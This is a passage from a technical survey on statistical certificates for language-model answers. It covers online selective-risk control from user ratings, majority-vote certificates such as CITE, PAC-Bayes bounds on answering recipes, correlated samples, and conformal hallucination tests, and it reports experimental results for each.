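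### From regret to selective risk

Suppose the service has published A answers in T rounds, and W of those answers were wrong. The violation, V = W − αA, is the number of wrong answers beyond the allowed αA. Selective risk is within the target α exactly when V is zero or negative.

The key lemma follows from comparing the service with a threshold so high that it always abstains. From the table, the service's total loss is

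[(T − A) + λ(V + αT)] / (1 + λ),

and always abstaining costs T(1 + λα)/(1 + λ). Regret is measured against the best fixed threshold, which does at least as well as always abstaining, so regret is at least the difference between these two totals, (λV − A)/(1 + λ). Rearranging gives

V ≤ [A + (1 + λ) × regret] / λ.

With λ = √T, the first term is at most √T. If regret also grows like √T, the violation per round shrinks toward zero. The lemma makes no assumption about the questions and applies to any algorithm with a regret bound, whether the algorithm receives every grade or only ratings of published answers.

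The remaining step is to bound the regret, which requires limiting what an adversary knows. Before each round, the adversary may have seen all earlier questions, correct answers, thresholds, and decisions to publish or abstain. It may also know the algorithm, so it can calculate the current probability of each threshold. But it must fix the new question and its correct answer before the service draws the threshold for that round, without knowing the result of the draw. Otherwise, whenever the service was going to publish, the adversary could choose a question that the model gets wrong, and whenever the service was going to abstain, it could choose one that the model gets right.

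The service must therefore draw at random, because the adversary could predict every decision of a deterministic rule. These draws are the only source of chance in the theorem, whereas the earlier bounds on conditional risk treated the answers as random. A confidence of 95% means that, whatever strategy the adversary follows, at least 95% of the service's possible draws keep the violation within the bound.

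The theorem also assumes a rating for every published answer, which few services get. Some methods for prediction sets need less feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lists several that work with intermittent reports of errors, and proposes one that receives the correct label with a fixed probability on each round. A company using ExAUL could pay people to grade the answers that users don't rate, but would then lose much of the savings that make thumbs ratings attractive.

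### What the theorem allows after 30,000 questions

With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem for ExAUL bounds the violation per round by

V/T ≤ (A/T)/√T + (1 + 1/√T) × [4√(ln H / T) + (1/T + 1/√(T ln H)) × ln(2/δ)].

For 30,000 rounds, 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, the term 4√(ln H / T) is 0.061. The confidence term adds about 0.008, and the first term adds up to 0.006. The total permitted violation is about 0.075 per round, or about 2,250 wrong answers beyond the allowance.

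One of the experiments has this length and a target of 0.05, so the permitted violation is larger than the target. The theorem guarantees a selective risk of at most 12.5% if the service answers every question, but only about 19% if it answers half of them, because the same number of extra errors is spread over fewer answers. The permitted violation shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing it to 0.01 per round would take about 1.7 million questions. The company must also choose the length of the stream beforehand, because λ and the learning rate depend on it. The theorem applies only at that length, not at earlier checks.

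Control was much better in the experiments, which used GPT-5.4 and the smaller open model Llama-3.1-8B and based confidence on agreement among five sampled answers. GPT-5.4-nano stood in for the users, and its grades matched human grades on about 92% of a sample of responses. These are the results on 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, with a target of 20%.

| Selective risk | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
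|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Standard bandit algorithm | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Algorithm that sees every grade | 16.6% | 17.2% |

ExAUL met the target for both models, though the theorem would have allowed an error rate of at least 27.5%. The standard algorithm needed a far longer stream, and the researchers repeated the data for 3 million rounds to show it approaching its target. A gap between the proved bound and the observed error rate is unsurprising, because a worst-case theorem must also cover much harder question sequences than these. The company can certify only the proved figure, but the experiments give it good reason to expect a lower error rate on streams like the ones tested.

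### Shifts, a hostile agent and a dialogue

The next tests changed the questions midway. One used 15,000 questions from TriviaQA, then 15,000 from Natural Questions, which is harder for both models. The target selective risk was 10%. The standard algorithm's selective risk jumped right after the change, while ExAUL kept its risk under control. ExAUL also controlled risk better when the two collections alternated every 3,000 questions or when one gradually replaced the other. After a shift to medical exam questions, selective risk stayed close to the target, but the service abstained more often.

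Lee, Jung and Park also had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, choose questions to make the service publish wrong answers and withhold right ones. They showed it the history of the service's decisions. At first GPT-5.4-mini asked only hard questions, so the service abstained more. It then mixed hard questions that GPT-5.4 answered with high confidence and easy ones that GPT-5.4 answered with low confidence. Selective risk stayed below the 20% target over 15,000 rounds.

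This is encouraging, but the questioner was weaker than the adversary the theorem allows. It had no information about the algorithm or the confidence score, and a language model following a prompt may be far from the best possible attacker.

In the dialogue test, GPT-5.4-mini played a user who asked questions about a passage of text and moved to another passage after at most ten turns. GPT-5.4 answered, and a second copy of GPT-5.4-mini rated the answers. Selective risk fell steadily to about 0.11 after 15,000 rounds, compared with a target of 0.10 and about 0.19 without abstention. For a stream this short, the theorem permits a violation of 0.107 per round, or a selective risk of 0.207 if the service answers everything. That is above the 0.19 measured without abstention, so the theorem alone couldn't have shown that ExAUL would do better than a service that never abstains.

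Two further experiments changed what the method learns from. In the first, selective risk exceeded the 20% target by at most 0.8 percentage points when the researchers randomly flipped 10% of the ratings on Natural Questions, and by at most 2.9 points when they flipped 20%. Users' mistakes are unlikely to be random, since users may be more likely to approve a false answer if it is well written. The second experiment treated each claim in a longer answer as a separate round. On 3,528 claims by GPT-5.4-nano, repeated five times, ExAUL reduced the share of false claims from 48% to 25%, below the 30% target, but kept only 32% of the claims.

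### When hard questions dominate

ExAUL missed its target most clearly on streams that mixed the two collections unevenly. Each stream had 60,000 questions and a target of 0.10. In the steady streams, every question had the same chance of coming from Natural Questions. The others had a block of TriviaQA questions followed by a block of Natural Questions. The table gives ExAUL's selective risk for different shares of Natural Questions.

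| Stream and model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.105 | 0.138 |
| Steady, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.130 |
| Two blocks, GPT-5.4 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Two blocks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.084 | 0.094 | 0.107 | 0.124 |

Risk was below the target in every stream made up mostly of TriviaQA questions, and above it in all but one of those made up mostly of Natural Questions. These misses don't contradict the theorem, which permits a violation of about 0.053 per round at this stream length. Lee, Jung and Park attribute them to the difficulty of the questions rather than to a failure of the learner. This seems a reasonable defense of the algorithm, but a company that had promised a risk of at most 10% would still have exceeded it in those streams.

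The confidence score probably contributed. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the maximum confidence score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with tied scores, so on Natural Questions alone, a target below 14.8% pushes ExAUL toward abstaining on everything. The measured selective risk can then stay high because it depends on the few answers published while the method was still learning. If a service publishes one wrong answer and then abstains forever, its selective risk is 100%, but its violation is less than one error. The theorem bounds the violation, and its bound on selective risk becomes useless when the answer rate is close to zero.

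Even in streams that met the target overall, selective risk was much higher on Natural Questions (between 0.16 and 0.21) than on TriviaQA (between 0.05 and 0.07). The risk on each collection hardly changed with the mix.

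## Repeated samples of one answer: agreement, dependence and correctness

ExAUL needs grades to set how much agreement among samples to require. Other certificates rely on agreement alone. They start from self-consistency, in which a system asks the model the same question several times and returns the most frequent answer. Finding the most frequent answer requires deciding which answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free text needs an extra step that groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does.

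If the model answers from scratch each time, every possible answer to a question has a fixed probability. The most probable answer is called the mode. In a small sample, another answer may get the most votes by chance, and a self-consistency certificate puts an upper bound on the probability of this mistake.

Suppose the question has k possible answers and the mode's probability exceeds that of the next answer by δ. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, use Hoeffding's inequality to show that for n independent samples

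P(the most frequent answer isn't the mode) ≤ (k − 1) exp(−nδ²/2).

With five possible answers, this bound falls to 5% at 220 samples if the gap is 0.2, and at 877 samples if the gap is 0.1. The company doesn't know the gap or the number of possible answers, so it can't use the bound to choose n.

### Sampling until the leader is clear

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate uses the votes to determine when to stop sampling. Before each new sample, it records the current leader and runner-up, then makes two bets that work like the bets against a high error rate.

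| New sample | Evidence that the leader beats the runner-up | Evidence that the leader beats all remaining answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| The runner-up | × 0.5 | unchanged |
| Any other answer | unchanged | × 0.5 |

The factors in the table are for one stake. The method averages over many stakes or adjusts the stake to the votes so far. If the leader is no more probable than the runner-up, the evidence in the first column can't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. The same holds for the second column if the leader is no more probable than the remaining answers combined. The method stops when both columns reach 1/ε, which is 20 for ε = 0.05. Eight votes in a row for the leader would take both from 1 to about 25.6.

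Close races take much longer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate that if the top two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the method needs about

2(p₁ + p₂) ln(1/ε) / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples. For ε = 0.05, that is about 150 samples if the two answers split the probability 60 to 40, and about 600 if they split it 55 to 45.

The theorem's null hypothesis is that the current leader has no advantage in any round. Because the leader can change and evidence gathered under one leader carries over to the next, rejecting this hypothesis shows only that some leader had an advantage in some round, not that the final leader is the mode. The thresholds in *Conformal Selective Acting* have a similar limitation. The difference may rarely matter, since the method's rate of false certification never exceeded 1.4% in simulations that *CITE* reports at the 5% level.

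### When many rare answers share the probability

Suppose the leader has a probability of 30%, the runner-up has 10%, and sixty rare answers have 1% each. The leader is three times as probable as the runner-up, but the Martingale Majority Certificate also compares the leader's 30% with the rare answers' combined 60%. With the factors in the table, each new sample multiplies the evidence from that comparison by 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.85 on average, so the method will probably never stop. A more general version tests several runners-up separately, but here it would have to do this for more than thirty of the rare answers.

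*CITE* never adds rivals together. It takes one candidate answer, chosen before the votes it will count, and tests whether that answer is more probable than each of the others separately. The danger is that a strong rival may not have appeared yet. The method therefore tracks three quantities, each of which may fail with probability at most ε/3:

- evidence that the candidate beats the current runner-up;
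- a lower bound L on the candidate's probability;
- an upper bound U on the probability of any single answer that hasn't appeared.

It stops once the evidence reaches 3/ε, which is 60 for ε = 0.05, and L is above U.

An answer with probability u has probability (1 − u)ᵗ of not appearing in t samples. U is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most ε/3. Dividing by u accounts for the number of answers that could be unseen, since at most 1/u answers can have probability u or more. After 100 samples, U is about 6.6%, however many answers are possible.

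To see why the rule works, suppose some rival is at least as probable as the candidate. If the rival has appeared, it has no more votes than the runner-up, so the evidence against it is at least as strong as the evidence against the runner-up. The evidence against the rival reaches 3/ε with probability at most ε/3. If the rival hasn't appeared and both bounds hold, its probability is at most U and the candidate's is at least L, so L can't be above U. The three chances of failure add up to at most ε.

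*CITE* can certify the mode much more often than the Martingale Majority Certificate. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, *CITE* certified the mode in 93.2% of runs within 512 samples, while the older method did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, where the open model gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, *CITE* certified about twice as often as the older method within 1,024 samples. On emergency-room questions, where the answers were more concentrated, the two methods' rates never differed by more than 5.4 percentage points.

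### From the most frequent answer to the correct one

A company would like to conclude from such a certificate that the answer is correct. That argument has three premises:

1. The samples are independent draws from the model's answers to this prompt.
2. If so, the certified answer is the mode, except with probability at most ε.
3. The mode is the correct answer.

The company can make the samples independent by starting every answer from scratch. The theorems then show that the certified answer is the mode, but not that it is correct, however many samples the company draws. If a model has learned a popular myth, it will repeat the myth in almost every sample, and the company will certify it after a handful of them.

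*CITE* distinguishes its guarantee from correctness. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan argue that, without a verifier, the mode is the best available choice because it minimizes expected error under the model's own distribution. It would also minimize real errors if an answer that appears in 70% of samples were right 70% of the time, but that has to be tested empirically. They tested their stopping rule on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 90% confidence (ε = 0.1) and a budget of 100 samples. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rule used 74.9 samples per problem on average and lost no accuracy compared with using all 100, but only 62.2% of the final votes were correct. This figure includes problems that used up the budget without a certificate, so it isn't the accuracy of certified answers alone, but it shows that the 90% confidence level has little to do with accuracy.

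In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how agreement relates to correctness. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants sampled 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from models in OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, for 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a collection of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement provides limited information about correctness.

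The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Ding didn't run either certificate on these data, but both would almost certainly have certified such answers. With the factors in the table above, 40 votes for a steady leader and 10 against it give evidence of at least 1.5⁴⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10,800, and certification requires only 20. Nearly half of the certified answers would have been wrong, even though the certificates would have identified the mode correctly.

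The audit is limited because its participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, some GPQA answer keys may be wrong, and newer models have overtaken all of those tested. In a smaller run with recorded versions, gpt-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than gpt-4.1-mini's did, but the two models were equally accurate. The 48% may not hold for current models, but it refutes a general rule that strong agreement implies a correct answer.

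Some of the agreement also depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1's majority vote went to the same option in every order for only 56% of the questions. A certificate for one prompt can therefore fail to hold for the same question with its options reordered.

Asking models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In a small comparison, gpt-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About 5 matches (38%) would be expected by chance, after accounting for the letters each model tends to choose when it is wrong. Shared training data, common misconceptions and faulty questions could all explain the extra agreement.

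Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In a simulation on the same samples, stopping once the answers agreed reduced the number of samples needed by 60% without increasing the error rate of the majority answers.

### More samples can make the answer worse

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, state the problem as a law about margins. For a given question, let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. With b independent samples and m possible answers:

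- if Δ > 0, P(the vote is wrong) ≤ (m − 1) exp(−bΔ²/2);
- if Δ < 0, P(the vote is right) ≤ exp(−bΔ²/2).

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among 9 samples is right about 27% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples only about 2%. The extra samples make the system more likely to return the wrong answer, and they also make a certificate more likely.

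Li and Long took nine samples on each MATH-500 problem, and a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In most of these cases, the correct answer hadn't appeared in any sample. A wrong answer got at least six of the nine votes on 6.2% and 11.8% of problems, respectively. Nine votes give only a rough idea of the mode, so some of the narrower losses may be due to chance.

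Training a model to agree with itself has the same two-sided effect. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that rewarding a model for matching its own majority vote shifts probability toward its most common answer, so certifying that answer takes fewer samples. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without showing it any correct answers, on a related reward that favors a wide lead for the most common answer over the second most common. On MATH-500, accuracy with 100 votes rose from 62.2% to 85.6%, and the average number of samples needed fell from 74.9 to 67.2. But when the most common answer to a question is wrong, shifting probability toward it makes the error more frequent.

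### How graded questions supply the missing premise

The margin law splits a voting system's error rate into two parts. One part comes from questions where the correct answer is the unique mode, and it shrinks as the system takes more samples. The other part is the share of questions where it isn't. More samples can't reduce this share, and the company can't estimate it without grades.

Li and Long therefore grade the final answers to a set of i.i.d. calibration questions. They use "recipe" to mean a complete way of answering a question, including the prompt, the number of samples and the rule for breaking ties. The company can try many recipes on the same graded questions, stop grading at any time, and deploy the recipe that looks best.

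A PAC-Bayes bound pays for this freedom by charging each recipe according to the weight it received before anyone saw the grades. With equal weights on M recipes, the following holds for all recipes and all n at once, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is now a failure probability):

kl(observed error rate, true error rate) ≤ [ln M + ln(2√n × n(n + 1)/δ)] / n,

where kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two rates are.

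In one experiment, gpt-4.1-mini answered 659 math problems from GSM8K. The best of four recipes took five samples and had an error rate of 3.9%, both on these problems and on 660 further ones. The right-hand side is 21.3/659, or 0.032, which gives an upper bound of 10.9% on the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of 8.7% for a single recipe and a fixed number of questions. Choosing among four recipes adds only ln 4, or 1.4, to the 21.3, so most of the difference comes from allowing the experiment to stop at any time. On 250 graded problems from MATH-500, the same model had an observed error rate of 28.0% and a bound of 47.0%.

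An error bound that ignores the selection can be too low. Li and Long repeatedly drew 150 calibration questions, picked the best of roughly two dozen recipes and computed an ordinary 95% bound for it. For one model, the bound was below the error rate on the remaining questions in 22.5% of draws. The PAC-Bayes bound was never too low in these tests.

A recipe can include an agreement-based stopping rule. One recipe for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K stopped as soon as the leading answer was three votes ahead, or after nine samples. Its certified error rate was 15.4%, compared with 14.5% for a fixed 17 samples, and its certified average token use was 1,755 instead of 5,458. The company can thus use agreement to save computation and base its claim about correctness on the grades. The PAC-Bayes certificate covers correctness only on average over questions from the same source, so the company can't use it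 to make a claim about a particular question. The mode certificate does apply to the question a user typed, but it doesn't cover correctness.

### Two hypotheses when samples share a hidden state

The argument also assumes that the samples are independent, which is false if answers branch from a shared opening. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that this dependence changes which hypothesis a certificate tests. They use a few pilot samples to choose an answer, then score each later sample +1 if it matches that answer and −1 if it doesn't. A positive average score means the chosen answer gets more than half of the votes. The hidden state, here the shared opening, sets the chance of a match, and the samples are independent given that state.

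Suppose 30% of openings lead the model to say "Graz" nine times in ten, and the other 70% lead it to say "Graz" twice in ten. The average score is 0.8 for the first group and −0.6 for the second, so over all openings it is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.18. The company could test either of two null hypotheses:

- the realized null: for the opening drawn in this batch, "Graz" gets at most half of the votes;
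- the population null: on average over openings, "Graz" gets at most half of the votes.

In this example the population null is true, but the realized null is false in 30% of batches. With enough samples, the wealth of a betting test with a stake of 0.5 will almost always reach 20 in those batches. The test would therefore falsely reject the population null about 30% of the time or more, instead of at most 5%.

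The supermartingale argument fails for the population null because earlier votes are evidence about the opening. After a run of votes for "Graz", the opening probably favors "Graz", so the next bet on it is profitable on average. Once the opening is fixed, earlier votes don't help predict the next one. If that opening gives "Graz" at most half of the votes, no bet on "Graz" is profitable on average, so the 5% limit holds for the realized null and the company doesn't need to know how strong the correlation is.

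The same reasoning applies if an automatic checker grades each sample and the company bets on the grades instead of the votes. The bets then directly test the model's error rate on one prompt, which gives evidence about correctness. But if the samples share an opening, the bets test only the error rate after that opening.

### Why twenty samples can count as two

The earlier formula for how many independent samples a correlated batch is worth comes from a short calculation. Let σ_B² be the variance of the average score from one hidden state to another, and σ_W² the typical variance of single scores within a state. Two samples from one batch have only the hidden state in common, so their covariance is σ_B² and their correlation is

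ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²).

Taking n samples from the batch averages out only the variation within the state, so the variance of their mean is σ_B² + σ_W²/n. Writing σ² for the total σ_B² + σ_W², this equals

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Setting this variance equal to σ²/N, the variance of the mean of N independent scores, gives the effective sample size N = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.48, 20 samples are equivalent to 20/10.12, or about 2, independent samples. Drawing more samples cannot raise N above 1/ρ, which is about 2.1.

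This applies only to estimates of the population average. For estimates of the realized hypothesis, the effective sample size is the full 20, because the samples are independent once the state is fixed.

### Certificates that fired on hard problems

The prompt can also be the hidden state. A model may be consistent on easy prompts and scattered on hard ones, so a company that pools votes from many prompts to judge the model's overall consistency faces the same two hypotheses. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 300 GSM8K problems and 150 AIME problems. For each problem, they used 10 pilot samples to choose the answer and 20 more to test it.

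The correlation was similar on the two benchmarks, at 0.435 and 0.480, but the consequences differed. On GSM8K the average score was +0.96 and the model's answers were unanimous on 283 of the 300 problems, so the two hypotheses nearly always agreed. On AIME the average score was −0.15, so the chosen answer got about 42% of the votes on average. Even so, the single-prompt test reached 20, or "fired", on 24% of the problems.

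| Agreement among the 10 pilot samples | AIME problems | Average score of later samples | Share of tests that fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 60 | −0.70 | 0% |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 37 | −0.34 | 3% |
| Over 50%, up to 70% | 16 | −0.14 | 6% |
| Over 70%, up to 90% | 11 | +0.74 | 73% |
| Over 90% | 26 | +0.97 | 100% |

The 5% limit applies only to problems where the chosen answer really has at most half of the probability, so the 24% doesn't show that the certificate failed. All 36 firings came from the 49 problems where the chosen answer got more than half of the later votes, and none came from the other 101. A finite sample of votes can't prove that each firing was justified, but this pattern is what a valid test of single prompts would produce.

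The 36 certificates don't show that the model is consistent on AIME as a whole. They don't show that it is accurate either, since the most frequent answer was correct on only 38% of the problems. The researchers capped each response at 1,024 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics and may have made the answers vary more.

### Independence between prompts only

To test the population null, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe average the scores of each prompt's samples into a single score, U. The test multiplies its evidence by 1 + λU once per prompt, where λ is the stake. If the population average of U is zero or negative and the prompts are independent draws, the expected factor is at most 1 whatever happened on earlier prompts, so the 5% limit holds again. On resampled AIME data, this test never rejected the null.

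A simulation gives a clearer check because the truth is known. The population average score was zero or negative, but 37% of the simulated prompts had a positive average. The single-prompt certificate, used as a test of the population null, rejected it 32% of the time. The prompt-level test rejected it 3.3% of the time when the population average was exactly zero, which is the hardest case.

With a fixed total number of scored samples, the most precise estimate comes from taking one sample per prompt and using as many prompts as possible. Fixed costs change this. If each new prompt costs as much as c samples before scoring starts, the best number of scored samples per prompt is about

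√(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

The 10 pilot samples make c = 10. With ρ = 0.48, the formula gives 3.3, so scoring three samples per prompt would have used the budget better than scoring 20.

More generally, the company can treat everything that happens on one prompt as a single observation, as it did with the 50 article averages. The samples on a prompt can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the company fixes their number in advance.

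The same approach works for other properties of a whole run. Suppose the company wants to know how many answers a model can give to a prompt before it produces an unsafe one. For each of 99 prompts, it samples answers until one is unsafe or it reaches a fixed cap, and records the number of safe answers. If a new prompt is exchangeable with these, its number is at least the 10th smallest of the 99 with probability at least 90%, by the rank argument from conformal prediction.

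Claims about a single prompt are harder to justify. Without a measured correlation for shared openings, we can't tell how much a certificate for one opening differs from one for the whole prompt. The proof by Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe also requires a single hidden state that stays fixed for the whole batch. If the model's previous answers are in its context when it generates the next one, the probabilities may change with every sample, and there may be no fixed mode to certify. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe suggest assuming that the dependence fades over time, or grouping the samples into nearly independent blocks, but they leave arbitrary dependence as an open problem.

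## Uncertainty-score tests and certificates on factual questions

Wrong answers tend to vary more from sample to sample than correct ones, although agreement doesn't prove an answer correct. An uncertainty score measures this variation or a similar signal, and a test for hallucinations (fluent but false answers) flags answers whose score is too high. Many of these tests need no graded answers, so they appeal to companies that have none.

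### Four scores

The score that takes the least computation is the answer's likelihood, the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Every extra word lowers the product, so researchers usually average the log probabilities instead. A second score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. A third kind of score measures disagreement among several sampled answers.

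Differences in wording can distort both likelihood and simple measures of disagreement. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but they split the probability between them, so the model looks less certain than it is. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures disagreement about meaning instead. It puts two sampled answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. A cluster containing a share p of the samples adds −p ln p to the score.

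Suppose ten samples disagree about where the botanist was born.

| Meaning | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Vienna | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Linz | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all meant different things. Entropy computed over wordings would also be 2.30 if all ten answers were worded differently, even though six of them agree on Graz. A fuller version of the score uses the model's probabilities instead of the shares, but it performed about the same.

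Clustering isn't always reliable. When a model was asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, it sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

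### What a good ranking leaves open

Researchers usually compare uncertainty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five question datasets. Averaged over the 30 model-dataset pairs, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

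AUROC depends only on how the score orders the answers. It doesn't determine how many errors remain below a given threshold. Take 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and two invented scores:

- Score A ranks half of the wrong answers as more uncertain than every right answer, but scatters the other half at random among the right ones.
- Score B ranks half of the right answers as more certain than every wrong answer, and mixes the rest at random.

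Scores A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75. With score B, the system could answer its 350 most certain questions without error. With score A, about 17.6% (150/850) of even the most certain answers are wrong, so no threshold achieves a selective risk of 10%.

Similarly, in the *SHIFT-JEV* experiments, the choice of risk score greatly affected how often the smaller model exceeded its 10% limit. But Saeed and colleagues found that all their scores ranked errors almost identically.

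If a test flags 5% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the company publishes whatever the test doesn't flag, the error rate among the published answers also depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Model is 70% accurate | Model is 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers published | 665 | 380 |
| Wrong answers published | 150 | 300 |
| Selective risk | 18% | 44% |

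The test is the same in both columns. To bring selective risk down to 10% at the same false-alarm rate, it would have to flag about 75% of the wrong answers for the first model and 93% for the second. The company can't tell which figure applies without knowing the model's accuracy on its own users' questions, which it can only learn by grading answers.

### A test that limits false alarms

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines several uncertainty scores into a hallucination test and proves a bound on its false alarm rate. The null hypothesis is that the prompt is unlikely to produce a hallucination, so the calibration set contains only prompts that the model handles well.

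For each score, the method ranks the new prompt among the calibration prompts and computes a conformal p-value from that rank, as SConU does to reject unfamiliar questions. If the new prompt is also good and is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, each p-value has at most a 2% chance of being 0.02 or less.

The method uses four scores, so it gets four p-values, all computed from the same sampled answers and therefore strongly dependent. It sorts them and compares the j-th smallest with

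(α / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)) × j/4.

For α = 0.1, the cutoffs for the p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The method flags the prompt if any p-value is at or below its cutoff. With p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.15 and 0.40, the smallest is above 0.012, but the second smallest is below 0.024, so the method flags the prompt.

The sum in the denominator corrects for dependence, which can be shown by assigning points to each p-value. A p-value gets 1 point if it is at most 0.012, 1/2 if it is between 0.012 and 0.024, 1/3 in the next band, 1/4 in the last and none above that. Whenever the method flags a prompt, some number j of the p-values lie in the first j bands. Each of these gets at least 1/j, so the total is at least 1. For a good prompt, one p-value gets at most 0.012 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.025 points on average, so four get at most 0.1. Because the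 total is never negative, it can reach 1 at most 10% of the time, so the method flags a good prompt at most 10% of the time. This holds for any dependence among the p-values, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

This bounds the false alarm rate averaged over calibration sets. Li and colleagues also state a stronger guarantee, that the rate for a particular calibration set stays below α with high probability. This guarantee requires somewhat stricter cutoffs and a large calibration set, and they acknowledge that their 1,000 prompts were too few to make it strong.

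They tested LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-v2-Lite on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about text passages. For each prompt they sampled 20 answers and compared each with the reference answer by word overlap. A prompt counted as good if at least 18 answers passed. The table gives the share of bad prompts that each method flagged at a false alarm rate of 10%, as a range over the four models.

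| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% |
| Semantic entropy with another clustering method | 56–71% | 78–90% |
| Word overlap between samples | 40–73% | 30–57% |
| Spectral score (graded similarity between samples) | 61–68% | 85–89% |
| All four combined | 57–71% | 82–91% |

Combining the scores protects against relying on one that happens to fail, as word overlap did on TriviaQA. However, the spectral score alone had a better worst case on both collections. Li and colleagues also tuned the combination's cutoffs empirically to reach a 10% false alarm rate, so its figures don't come from the procedure with the proven guarantee.

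The proof limits how often good prompts are flagged but doesn't guarantee any detection rate for bad ones, so a detector that never flagged anything would satisfy it. In these experiments, more than half of the prompts were bad for each model. If 600 of 1,000 prompts are bad and 10% of the good ones are flagged, a detection rate of 91% leaves 414 prompts unflagged, of which 54 (13%) are bad. A detection rate of 57% leaves 618 unflagged, of which 258 (42%) are bad.

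### Choosing the other null hypothesis

The company could instead calibrate on wrong answers, test the null hypothesis that a new answer is wrong, and publish the answer if that hypothesis is rejected. At the 5% level, it would publish at most 5% of wrong answers on average. This is closer to what the company wants, but it still doesn't bound selective risk. If 600 of 1,000 answers are wrong, about 30 of them may be published, and if only 50 right answers are published too, 37.5% of the published answers are wrong. Conformal alignment, an earlier method, limits the expected share of errors among the selected answers by choosing the cutoff for a whole batch of questions together.

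The same kind of p-value can support a claim about a set of answers. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (Ye, 2025) tests each option of a multiple-choice question against the null hypothesis that it is correct, and removes the option if the test rejects that hypothesis. At the 10% level, the procedure removed the correct option on about 9% of MMLU questions for each of seven models. On average, about two options remained per question for three of the models, and three for a fourth.

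"Controls the error rate at 10%" could describe any of these procedures. Depending on the null hypothesis, the 10% refers to right answers that the test flags, wrong answers that it lets through, or correct options that it removes.

### Turning a score into a bound on selective risk

Bounding selective risk directly requires graded examples of both right and wrong answers. Selective generation, by Lee and colleagues, was an early method for doing this with free-text answers. Grading entailment by hand is expensive, so one version also uses ungraded answers, which an entailment model labels. Conformal prediction bounds how often that model mislabels them, so the final guarantee can account for these errors.

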